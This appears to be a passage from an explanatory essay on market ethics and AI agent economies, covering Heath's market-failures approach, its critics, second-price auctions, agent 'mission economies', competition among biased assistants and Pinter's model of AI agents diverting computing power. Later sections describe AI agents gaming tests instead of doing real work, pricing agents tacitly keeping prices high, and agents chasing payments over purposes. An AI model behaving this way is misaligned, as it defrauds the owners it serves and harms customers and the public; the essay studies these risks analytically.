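Heath criticizes the philosopher David Gauthier for holding that perfect competition leaves no need for morality. Heath replies that real markets never meet all the conditions for perfect competition, and that once one condition fails, meeting the others may not make the outcome more efficient. Economists call this the problem of the second best, and it also creates difficulties for Heath's own rules.

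The paint factories sold 40 barrels a day at $60, although the efficient number was 30 because the fumes from each barrel cost the neighbours $20. If the owners secretly agree to charge $70, they sell the efficient 30. Even if they maximise their joint profit and make only about 27, the daily net gain, counting the neighbours' losses, is about $889, up from $800 without the agreement. Heath's rules forbid both the pollution and the price-fixing, but the price-fixing increases the net gain while the pollution continues.

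Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, argues that Heath's rules do not apply when markets are imperfect. This probably goes too far, because a manager would need to know a great deal to be sure that a cartel was doing good, and would have a strong interest in believing that it was. A general ban on price-fixing may still be the best rule, but it would then be justified because it usually helps, rather than because economists have proved that perfect competition is efficient.

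In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue (2022) argue that Heath's approach permits serious harm even when competition is perfect. In their example, Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones. Red apples go out of fashion, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. The market is efficient both before and after the change, so nobody has done wrong under Heath's rules.

Endörfer and Larue add that Ann's loss brings no gain in efficiency that could justify it. This is not quite right, because customers who now prefer blue apples benefit from being able to buy them. But that benefit may be tiny, and Pareto efficiency gives no way to weigh it against Ann's life. Heath could say that the government should tax Bob to support Ann. Endörfer and Larue reply that Heath recommended efficiency partly because it offers gains without losers, and the tax would make Bob a loser. They suggest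 that traders should make mutually beneficial deals, avoid discrimination, and not exploit market failures when they can foresee that this will cause significant harm.

In *Efficient Markets and Alienation*, Maguire (2022) grants that efficiency may be the point of a market system, but denies that it is the only point of what people do in it. He imagines Morrie, a loyal employee who needs one more month of work to qualify for retirement. An employer committed to profit may feel sorry for him but will not keep him on. Maguire calls this commitment exclusionary, meaning that the employer does not act on certain reasons but need not deny that they are reasons, much as a teacher ignores a student's career prospects when marking an essay. Some employers are kind because kindness is profitable, but Maguire doubts that such an employer cares about Morrie, since the kindness would end once it stopped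 being profitable.

Maguire also questions the comparison with sport. Without golf, nobody would need to hit a small ball into a distant hole, so the purpose of the game can settle what golfers should try to do. But people would need houses and care in old age even without markets, so the purpose of a market cannot settle everything that a builder or a nurse should care about.

Maguire does not conclude that we should abolish markets, because he doesn't know whether any workable system would be better. His argument leaves Heath's limits on profit-seeking mostly intact, but it undermines the inference that because a market's purpose is efficiency, the people in it should attend only to profit. This may matter more when AI agents take over such decisions. A human employer might bend the rules and keep Morrie for another month, but an agent instructed to maximize profit may have no reason to.

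### The second-price auction

Few people who trade in an economy have any say in its design, but an auctioneer can choose the rules to suit a purpose. In the branch of economics called mechanism design, economists start from a desired outcome and look for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about.

Suppose a football club has one ticket left and wants it to go to whoever values it most. Ada, Ben and Cleo would again pay up to $10, $8 and $6. The club can't simply ask them, because all three have reason to exaggerate. If the highest bidder gets the ticket and pays what they bid, all three have reason to bid less than their limits. Ada might bid $7 and lose to Ben, who bids $7.50.

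In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, everyone submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ben could bid his true limit of $8, lower his bid to $5, or raise it to $11.

| Highest bid from a rival | Ben bids $5 | Ben bids $8 | Ben bids $11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | wins, gains $4 | wins, gains $4 | wins, gains $4 |
| $6 | no ticket | wins, gains $2 | wins, gains $2 |
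| $10 | no ticket | no ticket | wins, loses $2 |

Bidding $8 is at least as good for Ben as the alternatives in every row, and this holds whatever the others bid. His bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays if he does, so he wants to win exactly when the highest rival bid is below $8. A bid of $8 achieves this without him having to guess the other bids. If all three reason this way, Ada gets the ticket and pays $8. This achieves the club's purpose, although Ada only wanted a cheap ticket and Ben and Cleo wanted her to lose.

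The auction serves some purposes better than others. If Ada persuades Ben to stay away, she still wins but pays only Cleo's $6. A club that cares only about who gets the ticket loses nothing, but one that wants money loses $2. To raise more money, the club could refuse any bid below $9. Ada would then pay $9, but if she were ill that day, the ticket would go unsold although Ben would have paid $8. If the club wants the ticket to go to the keenest supporter, there may be no suitable auction, since Cleo might be both the keenest and the poorest.

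When a club auctions a ticket, the club pursues the purpose, and the auction is one of its tools. We can say that the auction's purpose is to find the highest bidder, just as we say that a knife's purpose is to cut. But if a programming error gives the ticket to the lowest bidder, nothing in the bidding corrects the error. The club has to notice it and repair the software. And if the club decides that the ticket should go to a child, the ticket will still go to the highest bidder until somebody changes the rules.

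Hayek and Buchanan denied that the market order has ends of its own, but they could accept that an auction has a purpose its designers gave it. No single group designed a whole market economy, however. When Heath writes about the purpose of a market economy, he means the justification for having competition at all. Legislators may act on that justification, but they can also disagree about it and so assign the economy different purposes.

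### Agent markets with a mission

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, ask whether people should design markets for AI agents in this way. They distinguish economies that emerge as more people use agents from economies that people build intentionally. They also ask how permeable an agent economy is, meaning how much it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge unplanned unless people change course. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

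"Virtual Agent Economies" favors markets that people can steer, including "mission economies" that coordinate agents around a collective goal, and proposes auctions as one tool. An auction could help on the street where all the cars began charging at midnight and overloaded the cable. Suppose five cars want to charge at midnight and the cable can carry three. Their agents bid $1.20, 90 cents, 70 cents, 40 cents and 10 cents. The three highest bidders charge at midnight and each pays the fourth-highest bid, 40 cents, while the other two cars wait until three o'clock. As in the second-price auction, each agent does best by bidding what a midnight slot is worth to its family. The auction keeps the cable from overloading, although no agent has that as its objective.

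Under these rules a poor family might always have to wait. The electricity company could prevent this by giving every family the same number of credits to bid with and not letting them buy more. Tomašev and colleagues, following an idea of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, similarly propose that each user start with the same amount of a special agent currency, so that all their agents have equal bargaining power. A separate currency might also help keep trouble in agent markets from spreading. Even with equal credits, families with better agents might do better. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users.

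A mission such as curing a disease is much harder to specify than the number of cars a cable can carry. A fund that pays agents for each promising drug may get thousands of candidates that look promising but do not work, because the agents respond to the payments rather than the purpose behind them. The training in *Agent Bazaar* had a similar weakness, since its score for a healthy market left out whether customers paid low prices.

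No single designer controls how permeable the boundary is between an agent economy and the human economy. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, that depends on many people's choices, so keeping the agent economy separate would require those people to cooperate.

### Competition among misaligned assistants

If designers cannot specify a purpose well enough for any one agent, competition between agents might still serve it. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who seeks advice from several AI assistants, none of which wants exactly what she wants. Their main condition is that some weighted mixture of the assistants' objectives comes close to hers. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the state of the world is y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the corresponding values for the k assistants or their makers. There must be weights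 w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to at most 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The smaller ε is, the better the mixture matches the user's values.

Their example is a doctor whose assistants come from rival drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs. Each company values the patient's benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1, but adds 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. Whichever drug she chooses, exactly one company gets its bonus, so the average of their values is the patient's benefit plus 0.15. Setting c at −0.15 makes the match perfect, although each assistant is badly biased.

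Each company chooses in advance how its assistant will converse, and the doctor knows these rules when she asks for advice. Collina and colleagues consider the Nash equilibria, where no company can gain by changing only its own assistant. Their first theorem applies when a single perfectly aligned assistant could teach the doctor which action is best, given everything that she and the assistants know. If the condition also holds, she does about as well in every equilibrium as she would with the aligned assistant.

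Any one company could make its assistant tell the doctor everything she needs, and she would then choose the best action. If both assistants steered her towards the first company's drug, for instance, the second company could win back patients by telling her the truth. In equilibrium, no company would gain by telling her everything, so each already does at least as well as it would if she chose the best action. The weighted mixture of their values must therefore also be at least as high as it would be if she chose that action. Since the mixture differs from the doctor's values by at most ε, she can fall short of her best result by at most 2ε.

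Collina and colleagues also prove results for less careful users. In one, the user honestly reports what she expects from each action and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. In another, she tests all the assistants and then relies only on the one that serves her best. This last guarantee needs no further assumption about what the user and the assistants know.

The condition fails if the biases point the same way. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and neither company gets a bonus when she does. The average of their values now favours both drugs over no drug by 0.15 more than it should. No constant c can remove this bias, and with equal weights the best choice still leaves an error of 0.075. Adding more drug companies that also prefer a prescription would not produce an assistant with a reason to say that the patient needs no drug.

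Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could hold among models whose makers all try to match the user's values but miss in different directions. To test this, they prompted a language model to play a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, then had a model rephrase the prompt 100 times to create imperfect imitations. The best mixture of the imitations was substantially closer to the original than any single imitation. This is weak evidence about real AI companies, because rephrasings of one prompt are likely to miss it in different directions. A test with opinion polls is more convincing, since the answers to be matched came from real people. Mixtures of language models' answers again came closer than any single model's across a wide range of questions.

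Even if the condition holds, the theorem's result also depends on the companies competing. The theorem assumes that they choose their assistants at the same time, and that each could benefit by departing from what the others are doing. The pricing agents that kept prices high show that rivals who meet repeatedly may not do so. If the drug companies settled into a similar pattern, the doctor could get bad advice even if her values perfectly matched the average of theirs.

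### When prices restrain AI agents

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) considers a different kind of misalignment. Each firm in his model gives an AI agent some computing power. The agent can use it for production or divert it to a task the owner does not want, such as passing a test without doing the work the test is supposed to measure. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score on this other task.

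Prices restrain the agents. If all the agents divert more computing power, firms have less use for human workers, and wages fall. Useful computing then becomes more valuable, both because it is scarcer and because the labour used with it is cheaper. An agent that cares about profit therefore has more reason to return to useful work.

This check depends on the agent's partial loyalty. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

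Pinter then adds a shared risk, an event that destroys much of what all firms produce and becomes more likely as the agents divert more computing power in total. He mentions the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as an example of harm outside an agent's own firm. The event in his model reduces profits but not the agents' scores, so as it becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive compared with diversion. If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can have several equilibria.

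In Pinter's illustration, the event destroys 99% of output, and there are three equilibria. The last two columns of the table follow from his equations. Output is 100% when agents divert nothing.

| Computing power diverted | Chance of the shared loss | Output before any loss | Output people can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% | 16% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% | 1% |

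The agents' objectives are the same in all three rows. If each agent expects the others to divert little, profits are fairly safe and it has reason to produce. If it expects them to divert a lot, it expects most profits to be lost anyway, so it pursues its score. When the risk is fixed, this feedback disappears and there is only one equilibrium. The feedback also disappears if the shared loss reduces the agents' scores in the same proportion as profits.

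These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Pinter asked leading AI models for more plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. These estimates are not measurements, and the models' more pessimistic scenarios implied much larger losses.

### Responsibility for outcomes nobody intended

People can be responsible for harm they did not intend. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message is to blame because he could have foreseen the danger and avoided it. When the cars overload the cable, the families are hard to blame by that standard, since each only wanted a charged car and none knew what the others' agents would do. The standard applies better to the company that sold the same agent to the whole street, which could have made the agents start at different times, and to the electricity supplier, which could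 have foreseen that a cheap rate from midnight would lead the agents to charge the cars all at once.

The owners of pricing agents are in a different position. They may not know at first why their profits are high, but once they learn that their agents are keeping prices up and leave them running, they can no longer say the outcome was unforeseeable. An owner might argue that if she acted alone, her competitors would not follow. Heath treats such pressure as a possible excuse, but it is also a reason for regulators to change the rules for everyone at once, and for the owner not to oppose the change.

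One possible rule is liability, which makes firms pay for the harm they cause. If the paint factories had to pay their neighbours $20 in compensation for each barrel, they would make the efficient 30 barrels. A fixed tax of $20 a barrel would have the same effect. If the filters then failed and the harm rose to $40 a barrel, liability would cut output to the new efficient level of 20, while the tax would leave output at 30 until someone raised the rate.

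But liability works only if victims can show who harmed them, which may be hard when thousands of agents trade faster than people can follow. Tomašev and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, which would help people tell which agents to trust. They also want safeguards in place before trading begins, because people will often be unable to intervene in time.

Liability also fails if the harm is greater than the responsible firm can pay. After a loss like the one in Pinter's illustration, hardly anyone would have the money to compensate anyone else. Rules for such risks therefore have to take effect before the harm occurs. Pinter considers charging firms for AI capacity, because each firm ignores the risk that its investment creates for others. He also considers having owners pay to verify what their agents do. More verification alone may not make people better off, since it raises wages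 and so makes useful computing less profitable, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can.

A regulator who adopts such a charge is also responsible for its side effects. In Pinter's two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity in one industry makes people better off, but a charge in the other makes them worse off.
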